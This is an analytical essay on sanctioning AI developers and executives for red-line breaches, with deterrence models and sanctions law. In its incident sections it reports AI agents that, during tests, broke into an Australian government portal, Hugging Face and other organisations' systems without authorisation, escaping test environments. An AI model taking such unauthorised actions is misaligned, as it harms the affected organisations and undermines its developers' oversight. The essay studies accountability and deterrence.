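# Punishing AI developers and executives, rather than states, for crossing international red lines

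## What it means to punish a developer instead of a state

When a country breaks an international rule, other countries usually put pressure on its government. Artificial intelligence complicates this because private companies build most of the leading systems, and a system can do harm that no government ordered. The alternative is to punish the company and its leaders directly. Other countries can freeze the assets of both, cut the company off from its suppliers, fine it under their own laws, or prosecute its leaders.

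The developer is the company that trains a model and decides how to test, secure and release it. Its home state is the country where it is based and whose law governs it first. An outside state is any other country that wants to punish it.

### Red lines and unchosen crossings

A red line is an agreed or declared prohibition on an AI use or behaviour, with consequences understood to follow a breach. The idea gained prominence with the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which campaigners launched on 22 September 2025 and presented at the United Nations General Assembly. More than 50 organisations and 200 prominent people, including former heads of state and Nobel and Turing prize winners, signed it. The signatories asked governments to reach a political agreement on red lines by the end of 2026.

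*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site that supports the Call, divides red lines into prohibitions on uses and prohibitions on behaviours. Prohibitions on uses bind people, so a ban on mass surveillance in public spaces applies to whoever deploys the system, even if the system is capable of it. Prohibitions on behaviours apply to the system's design. For example, a model must refuse to help with biological weapons however a user phrases the request, and it must not copy itself without human approval. The essay compares prohibitions on behaviours to the safeguards that prevent nuclear meltdowns and plane crashes.

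The division between forbidden uses and forbidden behaviours matters for punishment because a person normally decides on a forbidden use, while a forbidden behaviour may occur without anyone wanting it, simply because engineers failed to rule it out. A crossing occurs when an AI system, or someone using it, breaches a red line. An unchosen crossing is one that no government ordered or approved, and that the developer may not have intended either.

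Governments have not agreed on which red lines to draw. In December 2025 the nonprofit The Future Society gathered 76 experts from 16 countries in London to discuss possible lines. Its report, *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, lists seven areas that came up, including loss of human control, offensive cyber capabilities and autonomous control of critical infrastructure. The specific proposals had notable support among the experts but not full consensus. Existing prohibitions are mostly national or regional, such as the European Union's ban on social scoring, and many international commitments are voluntary. An outside state that punished a developer today would therefore mostly be enforcing its own law or declared position.

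Vague red lines make punishing a developer harder. Self-replication involves identifiable actions, so investigators could in principle establish whether it happened. "Power-seeking" is much vaguer, since a model that gathers computing resources for a harmless task might qualify. A company can reasonably object to a penalty for crossing a line that nobody could have identified beforehand.

Threats against governments are poorly suited to preventing crossings that those governments did not choose, because a threat works by changing a decision. A government weighs the threatened penalty against what it hopes to gain from the forbidden act. If it never considered the act, there is no such decision to change. The threat may still push the government to supervise its developers more strictly, but this effect is much less direct and depends on the government having the knowledge and legal powers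 to do so. Outsiders will also struggle to tell a careful government that had bad luck from a negligent one. If they carry out the threat, they penalise a whole population for a company's engineering failure.

The red-lines essay argues that fines and even criminal penalties on developers cannot deter behaviours that lead to an irreversible loss of human control, and that developers should instead have to prove safety in advance. This objection is strong against penalties imposed only after a catastrophe, but weaker against penalties for earlier and smaller failures, such as a skipped test or a late report, because regulators and courts are still there to impose them.

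### The Medicare portal incident

An Australian case from 2026 shows what a smaller failure can look like. Services Australia, the agency that administers the country's public health insurance system, Medicare, ran a public website called the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. The site provided aggregate figures on health spending and drug subsidies.

In June 2026 the US company OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was training and evaluating an experimental model that it did not intend to release and that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. One task was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. The model had difficulty finding the information. According to the company statement quoted at length in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026), the model took actions that OpenAI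 had not authorised. On 18 June an agent running on the model, meaning a program that carries out a task in many steps without supervision of each one, entered non-public parts of the portal.

*Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) dates the intrusion to early morning on 19 June in Australia, based on emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. OpenAI missed the intrusion at the time. In July its agents broke into Hugging Face, a US technology company, and OpenAI began reviewing earlier activity across billions of training and evaluation runs. By 12 August its security team had documented the Medicare case.

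OpenAI then waited another four weeks. On 10 September it emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for cybersecurity tips from the public. Staff found the message the following afternoon, almost 36 hours after it arrived, and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email. Only a small part of the delay was therefore Australia's own. Smalley and Greig (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, report that OpenAI said it had wanted time to investigate so it could give the government a full account. The company conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

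The known harm was modest. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) reports that the agent ran commands, retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files to the system. It calls this the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached anyone's medical records. Its agents had also been active on the websites of three other Australian public bodies, where the company says they reached no sensitive records. OpenAI's account of the credentials changed, since the email of 10 September had reported no evidence that they were accessed. Much of what the public knows about the damage comes from OpenAI's review, although SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reports that the government began a forensic investigation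 with help from the Australian Signals Directorate, its signals intelligence agency.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September, Australian time, after a telephone call with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He expressed "extreme concern" and complained that the company had taken "way too long" to inform the government, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). He said an inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges. His deputy, Richard Marles, called the data "not particularly sensitive" and was more worried that the agent had got past a weak barrier without being asked to.

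OpenAI apologised a few days later in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), writing, "We are sorry and working to do better in the future." It offered support to the affected agencies, money for cyber defence from a US$1 billion global fund, and an Australian task force to draw lessons from the incidents. Albanese's tone softened, and he described the company as constructive and open since the disclosure, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026). On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, repeated the apology in person before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney and said the company would support mandatory reporting of breaches. Altman had declined to appear, according to Pearlman's *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

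On 10 November Albanese called the incident "completely unacceptable" but acknowledged that its direct implications were minor. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that his government announced plans to address future incidents through changes to the criminal law and an AI safety regulator with powers to impose significant penalties. Albanese did not directly answer when asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law.

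The agent crossed no international red line, because governments had not agreed on one that covered what it did. The case is still a useful stand-in because it involved a foreign developer, a government victim, and an act that no official ordered and that the company says it did not intend. Most companies that have faced foreign sanctions or prosecution had done something deliberate, such as selling to a forbidden buyer, so those precedents only partly fit a case like this one.

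### Four ways to punish a developer

An outside state that wanted to go further than Australia did has four main instruments. The first is a targeted sanction, which is an asset freeze, transaction ban or travel ban on a named person or company. Officials impose it by adding the target's name to a sanctions list, a step called designation. Banks and businesses under that state's jurisdiction must then stop dealing with the target. A designated executive may be unable to hold a bank account or enter the country.

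Entity listing places a company on an export blacklist. Suppliers then need a licence to sell it controlled goods, and officials usually refuse to grant one. For an AI developer, the most important of these goods are advanced chips, which it needs to train and run large models.

Extraterritorial enforcement means applying one state's law to conduct or companies outside its territory. A regulator might fine a foreign developer because the developer has customers in the regulator's country or because the harm occurred there. The regulator might also order the developer to change a product or withdraw it from the market.

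In a criminal prosecution, the state charges the company or people in it. Most crimes require mens rea, a guilty state of mind such as intent, knowledge or recklessness, which will be hard to prove when a model did something its makers did not want. The state can also imprison defendants only if it can arrest them or have them extradited.

The instruments require different amounts of proof. Officials can usually sanction or blacklist a company without a trial, and the company must then fight to get off the list. A conviction requires evidence that satisfies a court, and a regulator's fine must usually withstand an appeal. Sanctions and blacklists are therefore quicker to use when the cause of a crossing is still in dispute, but they are also easier to misuse.

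Punishing a developer differs from several similar responses to AI harm. Sanctions on a country restrict trade or finance for a whole economy to change its government's behaviour. In a private damages claim, the injured party can sue for compensation, and settle, regardless of what any government wants. Through ordinary regulation, the developer's home state can require inspections and tests before anything goes wrong, without having to act across a border. Punishment from outside becomes attractive mainly where such regulation is weak. Sabotage and military force disable a system physically, for example by destroying a data centre, and raise questions about the law of war that a fine does not. These categories can overlap. An export blacklist disables as well as punishes, and if the listed company is its country's leading developer, the home government may treat the listing as an attack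 on the country.

### What the home state answers for

International law gives outside states another reason to punish the developer rather than its home government. Under the articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001, the conduct of private persons is not normally an act of the state, with exceptions chiefly for companies that act on a government's instructions or under its control. An American company's mistake therefore does not automatically put the United States in breach of international law.

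A state may still owe a duty of due diligence, meaning reasonable efforts to stop people on its territory from seriously harming other states. In the classic case, *Corfu Channel* (1949), mines in Albanian waters had damaged two British warships and killed sailors. The International Court of Justice held Albania responsible, without finding that it had laid the mines, because it must have known of them and gave no warning. Governments disagree about how far such a binding duty extends to cyber operations, and the question is even newer for AI agents.

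It is hard to hold a state responsible for an intrusion it had no way of knowing about. In the Medicare case, OpenAI itself did not discover the intrusion until August, so the US government had no evident way to prevent it in June, and Australia would have had little basis for holding the United States responsible. This limits Australia's options, because a state may take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful steps in reply to a wrong, only against a state that has itself broken an obligation. An outside state that proceeds against the company under its own law does not have to prove a breach by the home state, although it must still respect its own trade and investment treaties.

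### Five premises

Legal convenience does not show that the penalty will work. The case for going round the state needs five things to be true.

1. The government did not choose the crossing. If officials secretly ordered or approved it, punishing the company spares the people who made the decision. Australian ministers treated the Medicare intrusion as the unintended act of a company's agent. The same judgement would be harder to make about a developer that a government owns or directs.

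2. The developer can reduce the risk. OpenAI has since blocked live internet access in the research environments concerned, and it says its current monitoring would have detected the activity and alerted staff. Precautions were evidently available, and the speed of notification was in the company's hands throughout. But the red-lines essay doubts that developers of today's language models can show that their systems will stay within a given line. A threat may therefore buy a lower probability of crossings without buying compliance.

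3. Outsiders can hurt the developer. This depends on whether it has customers, assets, staff or suppliers within their reach. PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, which the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet produced after the breach, recommends encouraging leading AI companies to set up research and training in Australia in order to maximise the country's leverage over them. Leverage runs the other way too: participants in The Future Society's discussion expected companies to threaten to withdraw their services from places with strict rules.

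4. The home state will not cancel the hurt. It could compensate the company with subsidies, contracts or substitute supplies, a practice known as shielding, or it could retaliate against the punishing state. Australia's rules for social media had already angered the Trump administration before the breach, and in The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) the former Australian cyber negotiator Johanna Weaver names the US response as an open question.

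5. The side effects are worth it. Penalties can fall on customers and employees who had no part in the crossing, and they can sour relations with an ally. They can also discourage disclosure. Australia's security agencies had not detected the Medicare intrusion before OpenAI reported it, and the government was not confident that it knew what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed its officials on 22 September. A developer that expects a report to lead to prosecution has a reason to keep the next incident to itself.

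## Whether threatening the developer deters better

Economists treat deterrence as a comparison between what good conduct costs and what penalty a wrongdoer can expect. For an AI developer, the comparison starts with a precaution, such as watching every test run as it happens, that costs an amount c. A developer that cares only about money will pay for the precaution if

(q0 − q1) × d × s × L × (1 − r) > c

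The symbols have these meanings:

- q0 and q1 are the chances of a crossing without and with the precaution.
- d is the chance that someone detects the crossing and traces it to the developer.
- s is the chance that outside states then act.
- L is the loss they impose on the developer.
- r is the share of that loss that the home state makes good.

The left side is the expected saving, the average amount by which the precaution reduces the penalties the developer will pay. Because the terms multiply, the threat is ineffective if any one of them is near zero. The term q0 − q1 is zero if no available precaution works, L is zero if the developer has nothing within the outsiders' reach, and 1 − r is zero if the developer's home state compensates it in full.

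### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A precaution costs $200 million and lowers the chance of a crossing from 10% to 4%. Half of crossings are detected and traced (d = 0.5), and outside states act on three in ten of those (s = 0.3). Each time they act, they impose a loss of $10 billion, and the home state reimburses none of it.

Taking the precaution saves the developer an expected 0.06 × 0.5 × 0.3 × $10 billion, or $90 million, in penalties. The precaution costs $200 million, so the developer saves money by skipping it, and the threat fails even though the penalty is fifty times the precaution's cost.

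| Change to the example | Expected saving | Does the $200m precaution pay? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | $90m | No |
| Loss rises from $10bn to about $22bn | $200m | Breaks even |
| Chance that outsiders act rises from 0.3 to 0.8 | $240m | Yes |
| Every crossing is detected and traced | $180m | No |
| Chance of action is 0.8, but the home state makes good a fifth | $192m | No |

A government can easily raise the loss, L, by announcing a larger penalty, but s may then fall. A $22 billion penalty would hurt more customers and suppliers and anger the home state more than a smaller one would, so the developer may doubt that anyone would impose it. Outside states can raise s directly by committing themselves in advance, for instance with a law that requires a regulator to act once it has established certain facts. The last row of the table shows that a little help from the home state can undo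 a threat that is only just strong enough to deter.

Developers have reasons to be careful besides the threat of foreign punishment. They care about their reputations, they are subject to the law at home, and their staff do not want to cause a disaster. The foreign threat can therefore make a difference only to precautions that developers would otherwise leave out.

### The route through the government

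Now suppose that outside states threaten the home state's economy with the same $10 billion loss, and that there is a 0.8 chance they will act. Suppose also that the government would pass a tenth of the loss on to the developer through fines or cancelled contracts. The developer's expected saving from the precaution drops from $240 million to $24 million. The threatened loss to the country would have to exceed $83 billion to make it worthwhile for the developer.

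Outsiders are probably also less likely to punish a country than a company, because penalties on a whole country disrupt far more trade and invite retaliation from a government with many ways to retaliate. A developer could reasonably expect them to hesitate longer before doing so.

However, a government can order the developer to take the precaution and send inspectors to check, instead of passing the penalty on. It then weighs its expected saving of $240 million against the cost of writing and enforcing a rule, while the developer pays the $200 million for the precaution. A capable government that takes the threat seriously can achieve more than a foreign penalty on the company would, because it can demand records and stop a dangerous test before it causes harm.

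### Losses larger than the company

A penalty cannot take more from a company than the company has. Shavell (1986) analyzes how this limit affects incentives in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. A defendant is judgment-proof if it cannot pay in full what a court orders. Someone with assets of $30,000 will treat an accident that creates a $100,000 liability exactly like one that creates a $30,000 liability. Shavell's corporate example is an electric utility with assets of $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses, because the utility can lose at most $100 million.

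Let x be the cost of care, p(x) the chance of an accident, which falls as care increases, and ℓ the harm an accident does. The best x for society minimises x + p(x)ℓ. A company that must pay for any accident, but whose assets y are smaller than the harm, minimises x + p(x)y instead. It takes too little care, and if its assets are small enough it takes none. For an AI developer, L in the inequality can never exceed what the company is worth to its owners, even if crossing a red line could do many times more damage.

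The calculation so far assumes strict liability, under which the developer pays for any crossing, however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it failed to take proper care. Shavell shows that this strengthens the incentive, because taking proper care removes the risk of the penalty instead of only reducing it. In the invented example, the expected saving rises from $90 million to $150 million (q0 × d × s × L). The precaution is then worth taking once the loss exceeds about $13 billion, or once the chance of action exceeds 0.4. But someone has to decide which precautions count as proper care and establish whether the developer took them, which is hard to do from another country.

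Shavell also considers compulsory insurance, which makes the company pay for the risk in advance through its premium. This works if insurers can observe how careful the company is. Otherwise, a fully insured company has no reason to take care, and the insurance makes things worse. Insurers might well be unable to judge how careful an AI developer is, given that some developers have misunderstood their own test set-ups.

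A state could also require companies to hold a minimum amount of assets before they may operate. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that such rules can shut out companies that ought to be allowed to operate. His earlier article gives the example of a chemical plant where an accident could cause millions of dollars in losses, but accidents are so rare that the expected losses are only about $100,000. An owner who could easily afford the expected losses might still fail the asset test.

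For outside states, the most practical of Shavell's remedies may be to extend liability to others who can control the company and have assets of their own, such as its parent company. That helps against a small laboratory with a rich owner but does little against a small independent one.

### Harm that leaves no one to punish

The red-lines essay's objection about irreversible loss of control concerns s in the inequality. If a crossing destroys the institutions that would impose the penalty, s is zero, and no announced loss can make up for that. The company would presumably perish in the same catastrophe, so a fine could not make the outcome worse for it. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* instead demands proof in advance, following the example of nuclear power, where operators must demonstrate a very low probability of failure before they may start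 a plant.

Penalties for earlier and smaller failures avoid this problem only if small and large crossings share causes, so that a precaution against one also guards against the other. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 gives some reason to think they do. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a "warning shot" in which the company's models got out of a restricted test environment and attacked another company's systems without any human telling them to.

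In late May, one of OpenAI's teams noticed agents communicating in unauthorised ways and reaching the internet. The leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not understand what was happening. The company also had software that monitors a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. Outside states could penalise such failures, but a penalty for poor monitoring would do nothing about a model that behaves well until the one occasion when it does not, and there is no real substitute in that case for demanding proof in advance.

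### Who pays and who decides

Shareholders ultimately pay a company's fines, but executives decide how much testing to do. Suppose an executive owns 0.1% of the shares and will earn a large bonus if a model is released this year. A $10 billion loss to the company would cost the executive about $10 million, perhaps years later, and by then the executive may have sold the shares or changed jobs.

In principle, owners who fear a penalty on the company can give its managers reason to fear it too. They can tie bonuses to safety, claw back pay after a crossing and dismiss careless managers. It would then matter little whether a state fined the company or the manager. But no manager can repay $10 billion, so owners can pass on only a small part of such a loss to the manager who made the decision, and only if they know who that was.

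Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, argues that a corporate conviction does affect individuals, because it puts shareholders' capital and officers' careers and reputations at risk. Travel bans and personal criminal charges would affect executives more directly, but they create problems of proof and fairness that a corporate fine avoids.

### Rivals who do not wait

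Precautions take time as well as money. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models, moved staff to security and safety work, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It reported "significant cost and delays to frontier research". For a company racing against others, a few lost months may matter more than the engineers' salaries, so the full cost of a precaution, c, may be several times what the accounts show.

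A developer loses less by delaying when a threat covers every serious competitor, because its rivals have to slow down too. But if outside states can hurt only developers with foreign customers, and not those that sell mainly at home, the exposed companies pay for precautions and lose ground to the others. Threatening one developer with a larger penalty may therefore also increase what it loses by complying.

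Yet no foreign government had punished OpenAI when it accepted these delays. That suggests the other motives are strong, at least after a public embarrassment. It is weaker evidence of how much a developer will spend before its first serious incident, when the danger is still hypothetical and the managers may greatly underestimate q0.

### Certainty and severity

In the inequality, doubling the loss makes up for halving the chance of detection. The economist Gary Becker concluded from this in 1968 that, because finding offenders is expensive and fining them is cheap, an authority should catch fewer of them and fine each one more. Kaplow and Shavell restate his conclusion in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994).

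Criminologists have found that people do not respond so neatly. Nagin, in *Deterrence*, concludes from the research on ordinary crime that the certainty of being caught deters more than the severity of what follows. The evidence on severity is mostly discouraging:

- In California, where a third serious conviction brings at least 25 years in prison, people with two such convictions had arrest rates about 20% lower than similar people with one. The extra imprisonment probably cost far more than the avoided crimes were worth.
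- Longer federal sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent deterrent effect.
- Young men in the United States put their chance of jail for car theft 5.2 percentage points higher once they were old enough for the adult courts. The study found no convincing change in the offences they reported committing.

Short punishments can work when they are nearly certain. In a randomised trial on unpaid court fines, people paid much more readily when they faced imminent imprisonment, even briefly. Nagin takes this to mean that each extra year on a long sentence adds less deterrence than the one before, and possibly none. This may be partly because friends, family and employers react to the arrest itself, whatever sentence follows.

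Nagin also points out that the certainty of punishment depends on the probability of each step, from arrest to conviction to prison, and that equal improvements at different steps do not necessarily deter equally. When an AI red line is crossed, someone must notice the event and trace it to a developer, and foreign governments must then decide to act. His evidence favours spending effort on d and s before increasing L.

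That inference carries some risk, because a company with lawyers and accountants may calculate more coolly than an eighteen-year-old car thief and may care more about the size of a fine. However, studies of companies provide little evidence that harsher penalties deter better. *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 106 studies of laws, inspections, fines and other official measures against corporate offending. It divided them into 40 possible categories by type of measure, study design, and whether the study followed individuals, companies or places. Only 19 categories had enough data to calculate an average effect.

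Most of the 19 averages pointed towards less offending but were not statistically significant, so chance could explain them. A few pointed towards more offending. Punitive sanctions, the measure closest to what outside states would use, were studied with considerably more data than laws were, but still produced few significant results. Laws had a modest effect on companies, but only in studies that compared different companies at a single point in time rather than following them over time. Studies with weaker designs were also more likely to find that a measure worked, so the true effects may be smaller than the averages.

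A later analysis by the same team, *What Works?* (Schell-Busey and colleagues, 2016), is somewhat more encouraging. It combined 80 effect estimates from 58 studies. Regulatory policy, which includes inspections, was the only measure that significantly reduced offending by companies when used alone, and it did so only in some types of study. Combinations of several measures consistently reduced offending by a significant amount.

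An outside state usually cannot send inspectors into a foreign developer's offices, so it would be relying on penalties alone, which have only weak support in the corporate research. The studies also cover offences under domestic law, such as price-fixing, pollution and breaches of workplace safety. Pollution and workplace accidents are closer to an unintended crossing than price-fixing is, because the company may not have wanted them to happen. None of the studies tests a foreign government's threat against a developer whose software misbehaved.

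### Who finds out about a crossing

The research gives detection a large role in deterrence, and in AI much of the evidence is on the developer's own computers. The company that might be punished holds the records of what a model was asked to do, what it did and what reasoning it wrote down.

The Hugging Face incident shows how much a victim can learn without those records. Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, was attacked over a weekend in July 2026. The intruders spread through parts of its systems before its own security tools detected them. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack and had reached some internal datasets and credentials. The company had hired forensic specialists, told law enforcement and reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, but it still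 did not know which model was responsible or whose it was.

The developer itself identified the attacker. An alert on OpenAI's systems on 19 July led its staff to investigate, and the next day they linked their findings to the attack. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had carried it out during an internal test. According to Slabe, an outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups, later found that around 700 agents had taken part. Despite its scale, the operation had run for days before OpenAI's security staff understood it.

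Further disclosure also depended on OpenAI. Executives elsewhere in the industry pressed for details, but OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions, saying the investigation was still under way, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). The full technical report came out on 26 August. The law firm Trowers & Hamlins took the view that no law had required OpenAI to disclose the incident at all.

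OpenAI's announcement prompted its competitor Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to search its own records. Starting on 23 July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test sessions in which a model could have reached the internet. It found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which models had broken into real organisations' systems during what was supposed to be a closed exercise. Anthropic told the three organisations on 27 July and published its findings three days later. According to its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the two organisations it had managed to reach had noticed nothing. The intrusions might never have come to light without the search.

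The search also missed a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic's staff came across in August while collecting records for METR to examine. They then widened the search to about 481 million records, flagged 9.2 million for closer review and found nothing else as serious. In July, Anthropic had described the events as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models, which had apparently believed they were in a simulation. After more analysis, it concluded instead that the models had read the evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly. A foreign regulator relying on the July account would have formed a milder view of what went wrong, although Anthropic appears to have published it in good faith.

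OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures differ as evidence of willingness to come forward. When OpenAI identified itself, the victim had already gone public and contacted the police, and investigators might have traced the attack anyway. Anthropic had much less reason to expect discovery, but disclosing also let it compare its record with a rival's, and its report lists how its incidents differed from OpenAI's.

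A state with access to a model can find some problems without relying on the developer. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported on 4 August that a Claude model had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during the institute's testing, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. But nobody can calculate d from the known incidents, because they don't include the ones that stayed hidden. The January intrusion went unreported for about seven months, and the Medicare intrusion for almost three.

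### When punishment discourages reporting

Disclosure can already expose a developer to legal action. Slabe reports that Alabama subpoenaed OpenAI under the state's consumer-protection laws in August 2026, after 15 US states had demanded records and tighter controls. A foreign penalty would give developers another reason to stay silent. If outsiders have a 50% chance of tracing a red-line crossing without the developer's help, a developer that stays silent halves its risk of punishment.

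The effect can also apply to the precaution itself. In the version of the invented example where outsiders act with probability 0.8, the $200 million precaution saves $240 million, so it pays for itself. Suppose the precaution is a monitoring system whose records cause every crossing to become known through leaks, court orders or a duty to report.

Without monitoring, the developer expects to lose 0.10 × 0.5 × 0.8 × $10 billion, or $400 million. With monitoring, crossings are rarer but outsiders learn of all of them, and the expected loss is 0.04 × 1 × 0.8 × $10 billion, or $320 million. The saving shrinks to $80 million, and the developer no longer buys the system. If the chance of detection without monitoring had been 0.3, monitoring would have increased the developer's expected penalties. A harsh threat can therefore discourage developers from monitoring, even though it was meant to encourage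 it.

Kaplow and Shavell's remedy is to encourage offenders to report themselves. An authority catches offenders with some probability and fines those it catches. It offers anyone who reports their own offence a smaller, certain fine, equal to or slightly below the penalty they could expect if they stayed silent. Offenders now prefer to report, but they gain nothing, or almost nothing, from the offer, so the offence is no more attractive than before. The authority also saves money, because it needs to examine only the people who have not come forward.

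In the example, a developer that stays silent after a crossing can expect to lose 0.5 × 0.8 × $10 billion, or $4 billion. Outside states would therefore charge just under $4 billion to a developer that reports a crossing. With monitoring, the developer expects to pay 0.04 × $4 billion, or $160 million, instead of $320 million. The saving from the precaution returns to $240 million, and the system is again worth buying.

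The model covers accidents as well as deliberate offences. Kaplow and Shavell mention a firm that takes precautions against pollution and reports a discharge when one happens. A developer that crosses a red line by accident is in a similar position. They add that early reports can limit the damage, for instance after a toxic spill. The discount should also shrink as investigators gather evidence, from a large reduction for a developer that comes forward before anyone suspects it to a small one for a developer that confesses when it is about to be caught.

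Reducing the penalty for developers that report themselves cannot make up for weak deterrence. If outsiders would trace only one crossing in twenty, the penalty after self-reporting has to fall to about $400 million, and the precaution then saves only $24 million. The authority can strengthen deterrence by punishing concealment much more severely than the crossing itself. Kaplow and Shavell point out that threatening to imprison those who hide an offence costs little, because nobody serves the sentence if everyone reports.

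Competition authorities use a related method against cartels, which are secret agreements between companies to fix prices or divide up markets. The European Commission waives the entire fine for the first member to report a cartel and offers smaller reductions to members that bring useful evidence later. The US Department of Justice offers immunity from prosecution to the first company that qualifies. Each member knows that any of the others could report first, so silence is risky even when the authorities suspect nothing.

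An AI crossing usually involves only one developer, so there is no accomplice who might report it first. Other people may still know about the crossing. Anthropic's incidents all took place in tests built by an outside company, and employees, cloud providers and independent evaluators can also come across the evidence. Rewards and legal protection for people who report crossings would give a developer some of a cartel member's worry about being reported, and would raise d without foreign inspectors.

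Kaplow and Shavell list reasons why offenders stay silent even when reporting earns a reduced penalty. The discount may be too small, the offender may underestimate the risk of being caught, or it may know that its own risk is unusually low. It may also not know that it has done anything wrong, as Anthropic did not until July. In that case, a discount helps only if the developer also has a reason to search its records, such as a separate penalty for failing to look.

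The model also assumes a single authority that keeps its word. But a developer facing several outside states has to guess what each will do with its report. If Australia accepts a reduced penalty and two other governments then use the same report to impose full ones, the developer would have done better not to report.

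## Asset freezes and travel bans

An asset freeze costs a developer money only if officials have the authority to impose it and banks carry it out. The United States, the European Union and the United Nations each have their own procedure for imposing freezes. The American procedure matters most to companies because many international payments are in dollars and pass through American banks.

### How a name gets onto a sanctions list

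A US designation needs a legal basis. Usually the president declares a national emergency under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 and issues an executive order describing the conduct that officials may punish. Congress can also pass its own sanctions law, as it did with the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which became law in January 2023 and targets trade secret theft.

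Staff at the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) assemble a file of evidence on the target from public records, police investigations and intelligence, and government lawyers review it. Officials only need reason to believe that the target meets the criteria for sanctions. They give no warning, because the target could move its money before the freeze.

OFAC publishes the target's name on its sanctions list, along with aliases, addresses and registration numbers. Gibson Dunn's *International Trade 2025 Year-End Update* (2026) explains that any of the target's property that comes within US jurisdiction is then frozen, and Americans may not do business with the target. The target still owns the property but cannot use it. Banks check their customers and payments against the list, and anyone holding the target's property must freeze it and report it to OFAC.

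Banks are cautious because OFAC can fine them even for a transaction they did not know was forbidden, according to *AI and Cyber-Enabled Tools Are Changing Sanctions Compliance Risks* (Shaheen, Connor and colleagues, 2026). Foreigners are also liable if they cause an American to violate sanctions. Using cryptocurrency only partly avoids these controls. In April 2026 Tether, which issues a digital currency pegged to the dollar, froze $344 million of it in coordination with OFAC.

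Under OFAC's 50 Percent Rule, a freeze also covers any company in which sanctioned parties together own at least half. If a sanctioned founder owned 30% of a developer and a sanctioned fund owned 25%, banks would have to freeze the developer's assets even though OFAC had never named it. A sanctioned founder's 49% stake would not trigger the rule alone. The EU applies a similar rule but also looks at who controls the company.

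Governments can grant exceptions through licences. A general licence covers everyone in a certain situation, such as customers who need a few months to end their contracts, while a specific licence covers one applicant. If a government froze the assets of a large AI developer, hospitals and businesses that relied on its models would probably need a general licence immediately.

Secondary sanctions extend the pressure to third parties. The US government can threaten to cut a foreign bank off from the American financial system if it keeps serving a target, even when the transaction has no other connection to the United States. It can also designate the target's supporters. Under an order against weapons proliferation, for example, the US Treasury designated the company Elite Energy for supporting another company, AE International. A cloud company that kept renting computers to a sanctioned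 AI developer might be designated in the same way.

A target can petition OFAC to be removed from the list by arguing that the designation was mistaken or that circumstances have changed. Governments also remove names for policy reasons. The Trump administration delisted hundreds of Syrian parties in 2025 to help the country's new government.

In the EU, a member state or the bloc's foreign policy chief proposes a name for the sanctions list, and all the national governments in the Council of the European Union must agree. *Council Decision (CFSP) 2024/1484* (2024), which covers repression in Russia, requires the Council to give the target its reasons, and to review the listing if the target submits observations or substantial new evidence appears. The decision also bans listed people from entering the EU, although a member state may admit its own nationals or someone who has to attend court.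 Governments must periodically renew EU sanctions unanimously, so a single government can bargain for names to be removed, as Hungary did in 2025.

The UN Security Council sets up each sanctions regime, and a committee of all 15 Council members normally decides by consensus whom to sanction. Every UN member must then apply the freeze or travel ban. UN sanctions would therefore have the widest possible reach, but the United States and China, where the leading developers are based, can each block them.

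### Whether existing laws cover an unchosen crossing

The authorities differ in the conduct they require.

| Legal basis | Whom officials can list | Does it cover an unchosen crossing? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US cyber sanctions order of 2015, as amended | Foreign persons responsible for, complicit in or engaged in cyber activity that poses a significant threat to the United States and has the purpose or effect of causing certain harms, such as disrupting critical infrastructure | Possibly |
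| Protecting American Intellectual Property Act | Foreign persons that knowingly engaged in or benefited from significant theft of American trade secrets, their supporters, companies they own or control, and certain executives | Only if it involved such a theft |
| EU cyber sanctions regime of 2019 | Those responsible for cyber-attacks from outside the EU with a significant effect, and their supporters | Doubtful |
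| EU regime on repression in Russia | Those responsible for serious abuses or repression in Russia, and their supporters and associates | Only if it contributed to such abuses |
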